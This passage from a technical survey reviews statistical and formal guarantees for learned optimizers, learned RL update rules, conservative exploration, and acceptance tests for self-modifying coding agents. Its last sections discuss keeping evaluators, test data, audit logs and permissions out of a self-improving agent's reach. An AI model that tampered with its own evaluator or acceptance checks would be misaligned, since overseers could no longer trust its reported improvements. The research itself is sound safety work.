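One can extend a statistical bound to a nearby distribution using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The probability of failure can therefore rise by at most this distance. For the two ranges of curvature the distance is 0.75, so the bound on the failure rate rises by 75 percentage points. The new bound is correct but too loose to be useful, and it doesn't account for how the optimizer behaves on the new problems.

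Park, Ranjan and Stellato (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine sample runs with performance estimation, which computes an algorithm's worst case over a class of functions. They find the distribution on which the algorithm does worst on average, among all those within a Wasserstein distance ε of the sample. This distance is how far the sampled points must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Each point represents a whole run by its function values and the inner products of its gradients and starting error. At ε = 0 the result is the average over the sample, and for large enough ε it is the ordinary worst case.

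Park and colleagues also bound the average error over the worst share α of problems, because a good overall average can hide a few very bad runs. They prove that for a broad family of random quadratics, this tail average approaches 1/α times the overall average as gradient descent runs longer. Almost all the remaining error then comes from the worst 5% or even 1% of problems, which have very small curvature.

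Ranjan and colleagues use the same calculation to train step sizes and momentum values, by minimizing the worst average loss within distance ε. In one test they fitted logistic regressions to credit data, then scaled up the features, which raises L. Ordinary training solved the most problems on the original distribution, but on the shifted one its average loss did not improve with more iterations. The robust version solved every shifted problem to a relative tolerance of 0.001. At the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, it solved more shifted problems than step sizes designed purely for the worst case.

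The guarantee covers a shifted distribution only if it lies within ε of the sample and its problems belong to the assumed class. Choosing ε in advance is difficult. In the main theorem, the ε that ensures coverage of the true distribution shrinks roughly like N^(−1/q), where N is the number of sample problems and q grows with the square of the number of iterations. For ten iterations q is 89, so halving ε would take about 6 × 10²⁶ times as many sample problems. Ranjan and colleagues choose ε by testing several values on validation data. This works well in their experiments, but nobody knows whether the true distribution lies within the chosen distance. Their method also trains only step sizes and momentum values, not neural networks, and every training step requires solving a convex program that grows quickly with the number of iterations.

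Zhou, Drgoňa and Dvorkin (2026), in *L2O-CCG*, study a narrower kind of shift, a change in the set of uncertain conditions. They plan a building's heating and cooling to cope with the worst case in this set. An LSTM-based optimizer searches for that case. The network receives only gradients, while a separate, hand-derived operation keeps the search inside the set. For a new set, the user changes only that operation, without retraining the network.

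The theorems bound how far the run on the new set deviates from the run on the old one. The extra error depends on how much the set's parameters changed, and it vanishes at steps where neither run touches the boundary of its set. The theorems do not bound the failure rate, and they require the objective to stay the same. They also assume that the network's outputs equal the settings of plain proximal gradient descent with step size 1/L, so they have little bearing on the trained LSTM.

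For box-shaped sets, the method reduced computing time from 87 to 0.8 seconds, with a final cost within 0.2% of the classical method's. On shifted sets, it stayed closer to the classical solutions than an earlier neural method did. An exact solver checks the true cost of each condition the LSTM proposes, but this check cannot detect a worse condition that the LSTM missed.

### Combining the two kinds of guarantee

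A learned optimizer can have both a worst-case and a statistical guarantee. Martin, Manchester and Furieri use their parametrization, in which every setting of the weights converges linearly on every function in the class. They draw the weights of the learned term from a probability distribution, so that PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the optimizer's average performance on new problems. If the distribution of problems shifts, the performance bound no longer holds, but the optimizer still converges on any function in the class.

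The failure rate of a guarded optimizer can also be bounded without new theory. One can treat the guarded optimizer as a single update rule, test it on held-out problems, and count a run as a failure if it takes more than, say, 50 steps. The guard's theorem still guarantees convergence, and the failure count adds information about speed, which the theorem for Safe-L2O does not address.

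## Learned reinforcement-learning rules with a built-in improvement guarantee

Learned optimizers can have a formula that makes them converge whatever their weights are, and some reinforcement-learning rules can be designed the same way. Meta-training chooses one part of the rule, and a theorem guarantees that, for every choice it could make, the agent's performance never falls and approaches the best possible. As with optimizers, the guarantee is proved under conditions much more idealized than those of real training.

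### Policies and policy updates

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards given less weight. A policy update uses the agent's experience to replace the old policy with one that should have a higher expected return.

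Updates often use the advantage A of an action, which is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the old policy, minus the expected return from following the old policy from the start. For example, suppose an episode ends after the agent presses one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. If the old policy presses each button half the time, its expected return is 0.5, so the left button has an advantage of 0.5 and the right button has an advantage of −0.5.

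An agent that knew all the advantages exactly could switch to the best action in every state. This method, called policy iteration, always improves the policy or leaves an optimal one unchanged. But in large problems neural networks have to estimate the advantages, and large policy changes based on those estimates make training unstable. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm from 2017, therefore discourages them. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO removes the incentive to push r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

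### The drift function

Researchers used to justify PPO as an approximation of an older method that had a proof, although PPO often exceeds the limits on which that proof depends. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave PPO a theorem of its own, together with infinitely many other algorithms. Each of them chooses the new policy π that maximizes

average over states s of [average advantage of π's actions in s − D(π|s)]

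The drift function D is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It has to meet two conditions:

- D is never negative, and it is zero at the old policy.
- The gradient of D with respect to the new policy is zero at the old policy.

The drift D must also be continuous. The algorithm may restrict the search to a neighborhood of the old policy, as long as the neighborhood contains every policy within some positive distance of the old one. The theorem then states that the expected return never falls and converges to the optimal return. If both terms weight states the same way, each update raises the return by at least the average drift over the starting states.

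PPO's drift function is the average, over the old policy's actions, of

max{(r − clip(r))·A, 0}

where clip(r) is the value closest to r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In the button example with ε = 0.2, moving from 50% to 60% left presses gives an average advantage of 0.1 and no drift. Moving to 90% gives an average advantage of 0.4 and a drift of 0.3, for the same total of 0.1. PPO therefore gains nothing by going beyond 60% in one update.

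### Why the return cannot fall

The proof has four steps.

1. The old policy scores zero, because its average advantage and its drift are both zero. The maximizer must score at least zero in every state. If it scored less in one state, keeping the old policy there would raise the total.
2. In every state, the new policy's average advantage is therefore at least its drift, which is not negative. A standard result says that such a policy has at least the old expected return from every state.
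3. The returns never fall and have an upper limit, so they converge.
4. Suppose the policies approached one that was not optimal. Moving a small fraction t of the way toward a better policy would gain an amount proportional to t. The drift has zero gradient there, so for small t it would cost much less than that, for example an amount proportional to t². The update would then make this move, which contradicts the assumption that the policies had settled.

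The button example shows why the gradient condition matters. Let p be the old probability of pressing left and p′ the new one. Each percentage point added to p raises the expected return by 0.01. If the penalty is 2|p′ − p|, it is twice the gain from any increase in p, so the policy stays at 50% forever. A penalty of 2(p′ − p)² lets the policy move from 50% to 75% and then to 100%.

The fourth step has a gap when an action's probability is zero. The theorem allows any starting policy, but if the old policy always presses the right button, PPO never samples the left one and can keep the same policy forever. Neural network policies normally avoid such a start because they give every action a positive probability. However, some probabilities may tend to zero during training, and PPO's drift function does not meet the conditions at such a limit. In the button example, exact PPO still converges,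 because each update removes at least a fifth of the remaining probability of pressing right.

Kuba and colleagues checked the theorem on three toy games, with four drift functions and a single run for each combination. Returns rose steadily to the optimum in all of them. Kuba and colleagues also suggest that the theorem explains why PPO performs so well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a drift of zero meets the conditions too. Zero drift gives policy iteration, which has the same guarantee but, as they note, is unstable with neural networks.

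### A network that always meets the conditions

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, replaced PPO's drift function with a small neural network and left the rest of PPO as it was. The network receives eight inputs: 1 − r, (1 − r)², log r and (log r)², each by itself and multiplied by A. All eight are zero at r = 1, where the new policy gives the action the same probability as the old one. The network has no bias terms, so its output N(r, A) is zero there as well. The penalty for each action is then

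max{N(r, A) + PPO's penalty − 0.000001, 0}

The max operation prevents negative values. Close to r = 1, PPO's penalty is zero and N is below one millionth, so the whole expression is exactly zero on a small interval and its gradient at r = 1 is also zero. Subtracting the tiny constant is essential because the network could otherwise produce something like max{1 − r, 0}, which has a kink at r = 1.

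The construction works for any weights, so meta-training cannot leave the space of valid drift functions. But some valid drift functions make learning extremely slow. For example, a network can closely approximate N = 10(r − 1)A, which penalizes every useful change at ten times its benefit once the penalty exceeds the tiny constant. In the button example, the first update would raise the probability of pressing left by only about one ten-millionth. The theorem still holds in this case because it gives no rate.

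Lu and colleagues searched for good weights using evolution strategies. In each of 672 rounds, they made 32 randomly perturbed versions of the network, trained an agent with each for 30 million steps, and shifted the weights toward the versions whose agents ended with higher returns. The resulting total of about 21,500 complete training runs took two days on four GPUs, all on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Because only the return at the end of training counted, the method avoided the short-horizon bias that affects many learned optimizers.

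Starting from PPO made a large difference. A network meta-trained without the PPO term, on several robot tasks with 350 TPUs for two days, performed much worse. It learned a form of clipping on its own, but only for actions with negative advantages.

### What meta-training found

The trained rule, called Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), differs from PPO mainly in two respects, and Lu and colleagues condensed both into a formula they named Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its penalty is

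- for A ≥ 0: max{(r − 1)A − 2·tanh((r − 1)A/2), 0}
- for A < 0: max{A·log r − 0.6·tanh(A·log r/0.6), 0}

For actions that look good, DPO gradually reduces the incentive to raise their probability. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, PPO removes this incentive at r = 1.2, while DPO still has 79% of its initial incentive at r = 2. The incentive falls faster for larger advantages, and at r = 2 it is weaker for an advantage of 3 than for an advantage of 1. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is useful because extreme advantages may be estimation errors.

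For actions that look bad, DPO penalizes large drops in probability. With A = −1, its objective is highest at r = 0.56, so it penalizes cutting the probability by more than about 44% in one update. With A = −3, the best ratio is 0.76, so DPO limits the decrease most for the worst-looking actions. PPO stops rewarding a decrease once the ratio reaches 0.8 but does not penalize a further one. As a result, agents trained with LPO or DPO spread their probability over more actions and keep exploring for longer.

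Lu and colleagues compared the three algorithms on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. LPO and DPO earned higher returns than PPO on most tasks and varied less between runs, although meta-training used only Ant. All three algorithms ran with settings that others had tuned for PPO on each task, which puts the new rules at a slight disadvantage. The paper shows these results as learning curves and gives no table of final returns. Perhaps the most useful result is that the two-line formula did as well as the network, because a reader can check the two conditions by hand for a formula. Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO code in which they trained it.

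Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the drift function change during training. They multiplied each of LPO's inputs by the fraction of training already completed and added the products as further inputs. The added inputs are also zero at r = 1, so the conditions still hold at every update. The new version outperformed LPO on tasks outside its meta-training. The guarantee of improvement at each update carries over directly, but the convergence guarantee does not, because it concerns an unlimited number of updates and the fraction reaches 1 when training ends.

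### Exact updates and real ones

The theorem requires each update to find the exact maximum using exact advantages, but deep reinforcement learning only approximates both. In the meta-training runs on Ant, the agent collected a batch of experience, passed over it four times in 32 mini-batches, and took a gradient step on each. These steps may stop short of the maximum. They also change the policy in many states at once because one network controls all of them, whereas the first step of the proof relies on changing the policy in a single state.

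Wrong advantages cause a more basic failure. If the agent in the button example estimates them with the wrong sign, an exact PPO update lowers the probability of pressing left from 50% to 40% or less, and the expected return falls too. The drift function limits the estimated gain from one update, but it cannot detect that the estimate is wrong. The loss guard for learned optimizers has a similar weakness when it compares noisy losses, but it measures the loss of the proposed point, while mirror learning adopts the new policy without testing it.

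The theorem also requires the update to give every state positive weight in the average, but an agent that learns only from its own experience gives no weight to states it never visits. It may therefore settle for a small nearby reward and never discover a larger one elsewhere.

For these reasons, the theorem does not guarantee that an LPO or DPO agent improves at every update in practice. The construction ensures only that the drift function will not cause a failure to converge if everything else is exact. Convergent parametrizations of optimizers offer a much stronger guarantee, because with a known L-smooth function those optimizers can carry out the steps that their theorems describe.

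### Improvement in return alone

Even an exact update improves only the expected return. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 2 half the time and −0.8 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.6, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will come to prefer it, although its worst outcome is much worse. If the reward omits something important, such as damage to the robot, the theorem does not guard against it. DPO also keeps trying actions that look bad, which helps exploration but could cause harm when an action is dangerous.

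Kuba and colleagues propose limiting the risk of changing from one policy to another by having the drift function D measure it. If the same weighting of states applies to both terms, their proof implies that the drift in a state, summed over all updates, is at most the optimal return from that state minus the initial return. An agent that can still gain 100 units of return could therefore take on at most 100 units of risk during training.

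This limit is less protective than it sounds. The agent could use up all 100 units in a single update if the expected gain were large enough. D also measures only the risk of changing the policy, so a dangerous policy that stays the same adds nothing to the total. The gradient condition excludes any risk that grows in proportion to the size of a small change, such as a fixed probability of an accident each time the robot tries a new action.

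### Rules discovered without these constraints

Google DeepMind gave up such guarantees for a much larger search space. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method that meta-trains a neural network to define the agent's entire loss function. LPO keeps PPO's hand-designed advantage estimates, but DiscoRL agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The network determines what these predictions represent and how the agent uses them. The network starts with random weights, and a large population of agents learns with it while meta-training adjusts it to raise their rewards.

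The team trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and another, Disco103, on 103 environments. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, including environments not used in meta-training. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used to discover it. Some of the learned predictions anticipated large rewards and future changes in the policy's randomness. A method that meta-trains only a drift function could not have discovered these predictions.

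Oh and colleagues support the rule with experiments but prove no theorem about improvement or convergence. No such theorem could hold for all possible weights, because the random network from which meta-training starts barely improves agents. Gaspard (2026) measured this in *GREMLIN* while training a DiscoRL-style rule on sixteen games that were themselves random neural networks. Before the rule was trained, agents that learned from it did about as well as agents that acted at random. An untrained LPO network, in contrast, is nearly equivalent to PPO.

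Gaspard also compared the released Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, on six ordinary tasks. The table shows average returns over five agents after 4 million steps.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
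| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four tasks, and on Breakout it was hardly better than the untrained rule. This does not contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard used much shorter training and small networks that read the game's memory instead of the screen. But it shows that one can infer little about such a rule outside the conditions in which it has been tested, even on a game from its meta-training. After about 225 million steps of agent training, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, GREMLIN's own rule improved on the untrained one on all six tasks but did not beat DQN on any of them.

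Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07, but when the trained agent was paired with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's progress had hidden the agent's decline. Disco103 did better in a cooking game, where it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO scored 18.49 with their own partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. PPO's theorem does not apply in these settings, because it assumes an environment that does not change as the partner learns.

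Other researchers now have language models write learning rules as code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this takes few trials if the search starts from a good existing algorithm, which fits the experience with LPO. The search in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) accepts any executable rule that keeps the agent's parameters in the permitted set, whether or not it improves the agent.

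*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite up to five components of three standard algorithms. The average return rose in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 84% for PPO. But most of these averages come from three runs and can hide failures. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average rose from 6.8 to 964.7, but the individual runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so two of the three did worse than the original algorithm's average. When the team started from stronger open-source code on nine tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%.

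A language model could also search for drift functions without losing the guarantee, and it would not need LPO's special inputs. If h(r, A) is any continuous function it writes, then

max{h(r, A) − h(1, A) − 0.000001, 0}

is zero near r = 1 and never negative, so it meets both conditions on the same terms as LPO's network. This would not cover most of what Li and colleagues change, since their programs also rewrite the value estimates and the rewards on which the theorem relies.

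## Fallbacks and acceptance tests for agents that learn while acting

A guarded optimizer can compute the loss at a proposed point and discard the point if the loss is too high. An agent that learns while acting usually finds out what an action does only by taking it, and it may not be able to undo the result. Its guard therefore has to evaluate an action, a new policy or a change to the agent's own code in advance, using past data, simulations or a proof. The fallback is usually to carry on as before, so most of the guarantees only limit how much worse the agent can do than it did before. An agent that was already doing badly can satisfy such a guarantee and still do badly.

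### Exploring within a budget

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. To find the best arm it has to try the others, and some of them are bad. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. They require that after every round t

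total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

where μ₀ is the average reward of a baseline arm and α is the fraction that the learner may give up. The budget is the difference between the two sides. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it.

For example, let μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and suppose no arm has a negative average reward. A baseline round earns 0.5 and the constraint requires 0.45, so 100 baseline rounds build up a budget of 5. A round with zero reward uses 0.45 of that budget, so the learner can take 11 such rounds, but a twelfth would break the constraint. After the 11 rounds, it has earned 50 in 111 rounds and needed 49.95.

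The algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method that always tries the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), meaning the arm that could plausibly be the best. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the average reward of every arm.
2. Propose the arm with the highest upper limit.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing this arm, using the lower limit for every non-baseline arm, including the proposed one.
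4. Play the proposed arm if this budget is not negative. Otherwise play the baseline.

If an arm turns out to be good, its lower limit rises and the earlier rounds in which the learner played it count for more, so the learner can explore further.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct and the constraint holds in every round. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. After n rounds it is at most of the order of

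√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternative arms and L is a logarithmic factor. Ordinary UCB has only the first term. The second is the price of the constraint, and it grows with n only through L. Halving α doubles it. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of about this size in the worst case. A simpler strategy, which first saves up enough for the worst possible exploration phase and then explores freely, does much worse. If exploration might lose 100 units of reward, the example above would require 2,000 baseline rounds before it could start.

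In simulations of Conservative UCB, the baseline arm had an average reward of 0.5, one arm had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests learners that see only which of two items a user prefers. Over 10,000 rounds on each of 50 random problems, one conservative algorithm never broke its constraint and had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained version. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm.

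The regret bound keeps the same form when the learner has to estimate the baseline's average reward. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that separate pessimistic estimates for the new action and the baseline can count the same error twice. Directly bounding the difference between the action and the baseline made the algorithm fall back on the baseline much less often.

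Other assumptions are harder to relax. The calculation needs a lower bound on the reward in one round, here zero, and it assumes that a bad round does not affect later ones. That is reasonable when a website visitor doesn't click, but not when a robot falls down the stairs. The budget also accumulates. After 10,000 baseline rounds, the learner in the example could go 1,111 rounds in a row with no reward without violating the constraint. Actual revenue can also fall below the limit by chance, because the constraint applies only to expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the actual reward instead, but assumes that the baseline always gives the same known reward.

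### Conservative exploration in reinforcement learning

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the constraint to agents whose actions affect later states. No agent can guarantee to always collect as much reward as the baseline would actually have collected, so the constraint uses the baseline's expected reward. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) proves a regret bound that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The method in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) needs no model of the environment and deploys a policy only if its estimated reward, based on data collected by other policies, meets the constraint.

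These methods still allow a long bad stretch after a long good one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore applies the limit to each episode separately, so an agent can no longer save up a budget. In the bandit example, a limit on every round would require an expected reward of at least 0.45 each time. The learner could still meet it by trying an unknown arm with a probability of 10% and playing the baseline otherwise. This spreads the risk evenly over time, but a single trial can still end badly.

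### Testing a policy before deploying it

An agent can also keep its old policy while it collects data, and switch to a new one only after it passes a statistical test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced this method in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) summarizes the method as using a confidence bound to check whether a candidate policy meets a specified performance requirement, such as matching the old policy's expected return.

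One can estimate the new policy's return without running it by reweighting old episodes. Suppose again that a left button gives a reward of 1, a right button gives 0, and the old policy presses each half the time. To evaluate a policy that presses left 80% of the time, one counts each left press 1.6 times and each right press 0.4 times, which gives the correct average of 0.8. Over a series of decisions, these weights multiply. An episode with 20 left presses in a row would count about 12,000 times. A few such episodes can dominate the estimate, so the test may need an enormous amount of data.

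Small improvements are hard to confirm even with direct observations. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old policy's expected return is 0.5, and the new policy averages 0.55 in trial runs. Confirming with 95% confidence that the new policy is better takes 600 independent episodes under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes no other assumption about the returns.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalized the idea to any measurable kind of bad behavior and published a revised version in *Science* in 2019. They call an algorithm a Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if its output a(D) on random data D satisfies

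Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses a function g that is positive when the behavior is unacceptable. A typical Seldonian algorithm selects a candidate using part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the existing policy. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also meet the condition, so one also has to measure how often an algorithm finds a useful solution.

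Thomas and colleagues tested this in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. They required that a new policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, although its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find safe improvements with three to six months of simulated data. In another test, on data from 43,303 university applicants, standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The Seldonian versions kept the two average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other with approximately 95% probability.

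The guarantee depends on future data resembling the old data, and some of the algorithms use Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed data. The guarantee also covers only the behavior that g measures, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prevent bad behavior the user never considered. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own output but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

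A test of average performance can also miss rare disasters. The method in *SMC-ES* (2026) instead bounds the share of scenarios in which a policy violates a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum. With confidence 1 − δ, this share is at most ε.

### Robot policies in new environments

A policy may pass its tests in familiar environments and fail in new ones. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) addresses this with the same PAC-Bayes bounds that limit the failure rates of learned optimizers, treating each environment as one sampled problem. It assumes that all environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown, and that any candidate policy can be run in the training environments, usually in simulation.

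In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to use a distance sensor to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. Training assigned a probability to each of 50 simple steering rules. The next table compares the success rate guaranteed at 99% confidence to the rate measured in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
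| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More environments hardly improved the policy, but they made the guarantee much tighter. For a neural network that guided a robot arm to grasp objects, 2,000 training objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. A drone steering policy with a guarantee of 88.6% from 1,000 simulated environments succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This fits the guarantee, but 20 flights alone show only that the success rate is above about 72%. The theorem also does not cover the difference between the simulator and the real drone.

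Majumdar and colleagues also derive a bound that allows some distribution shift, provided the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one has a known limit. They trained policies among mostly small obstacles and allowed a divergence of 0.0819, enough to cover a shift to larger ones. With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the measured rate on the larger obstacles was 91.8%. Training directly on the larger obstacles would have given a guarantee of 89.0%.

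A policy in this framework may depend on everything the robot has observed so far. The bound can therefore cover an agent that learns during a run of fixed length, provided it starts afresh in each environment. If it carries what it has learned from one environment to the next, the runs are no longer independent.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) tests the finished policy on separate environments, which avoids the PAC-Bayes penalty for moving far from the prior. Its risk bounds depend on the number of these environments but not on model size.

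### From proofs to benchmark scores

When an agent rewrites its own code, a bad change may also damage its ability to make good changes later. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes requiring a mathematical proof before every change. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment and a utility function to maximize. A proof searcher looks for a program and a proof that switching to this program is more useful than continuing to search. The proof thus has to account for all alternatives the machine might still find, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. According to his summary in *2006* (2007), the machine may even replace the proof searcher.

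This guarantee is stronger than any statistical test can give, but it requires axioms that describe the environment accurately enough to prove something useful. Proving that a rewrite will raise a coding agent's success rate from 80% to 81%, for example, would require axioms that describe the tasks users will bring. A machine that finds no such proof stays unchanged, however good the available changes are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementation was not feasible until capable language-model agents appeared, and the systems built since then have dropped the proof requirement.

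*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of proofs to evaluate changes. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result. New agents that can still edit code join the archive even if they score lower, because a worse version may lead to a better one. The score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. No theorem guarantees that any change is an improvement, and the agents cannot change the procedure that manages the archive.

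An agent's score is also a weak guide to how good its later versions will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure of how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) has a language model edit its own harness (the prompts, tools and other code around it) and accepts an edit only if pass rates do not drop. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but *Self-Harness* acknowledges that higher-stakes changes would require a stricter test.

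### An error budget for self-modification

Benchmark scores are noisy, so a change with no effect will score higher than the old version about half the time. An agent that tests hundreds of changes and accepts any that score higher will accept many useless ones. Testing each change at the 5% significance level isn't enough, because in 20 independent tests of useless changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

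Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Their framework, SGM, divides a total error budget δ among all tests, for example by giving test number k the level

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

These levels add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the first test may wrongly accept a change with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the tenth with 0.045%. If every test stays within its level, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is an improvement and the agent's true score never falls.

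One suitable test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and comparing the old and new versions on fresh examples. If each bet risks half the stake, a win for the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. When the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The agent can therefore check the stake after every example and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 1/αₖ. A version that won every comparison would need 10 examples to pass the first test and 19 to pass the tenth.

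The theorem assumes a fixed scoring rule, valid new test data for each candidate, and an agent that cannot modify the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. An SGM agent is therefore allowed to change much less of itself than a Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own proof searcher. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permissions out of the agent's reach, and lists verifiable guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research direction.

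In one test, the system had to choose how finely a numerical integration method should divide the interval. Accepting every change that looked good on eight examples led to at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM made no bad acceptances and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used almost nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level worked equally well with less computation. In four artificial settings, SGM made fewer errors than separate tests but ended with lower scores because it rejected more useful changes. Almost all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes that had no effect and so did no harm.

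Wu, Yin and colleagues also ran SGM on an image classifier. The first proposed change, further training at a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, and SGM accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the test showed no gain, so SGM rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

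Because the test levels shrink, an agent that follows such an error budget would eventually stop improving unless it could gather more evidence for later tests. If the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an unlimited run.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that accepts some bad changes in return for more good ones. It limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. Each acceptance makes later tests less strict, because one error is then a smaller share of the accepted changes. A language model decides how much of the remaining error budget to use on each candidate. If it judges badly, it can waste the budget on poor candidates, but the guarantee still holds.

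The team had language-model agents improve their own harnesses over 30 rounds. They used two models on three benchmarks and ran each of the six combinations five times. The table shows averages over all combinations. PACE is a test that limits the error probability for each change separately, and the two SGM rows use fixed statistical bounds instead of the betting test. The last column shows the largest fall in the score from an earlier peak.

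| Acceptance rule | Final gain, points | Accepted changes that did not improve the score | Largest drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The SGM variants accepted only three changes in total. The validation sets had 200 examples, and at that size Hoeffding's bound at the 2.5% level requires an average improvement of about 19 points. TRUST did better than PACE in all six combinations. It beat the rule of accepting any higher score by only 1.2 points on average, but its runs were much more stable.

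TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiments, a change counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, and up to 30% of accepted changes could be bad on average. Three changes that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 27 in total, and none would count as bad. Wu, Yin and colleagues note that researchers had already studied this gradual decline in medical software, where it is called bio-creep.

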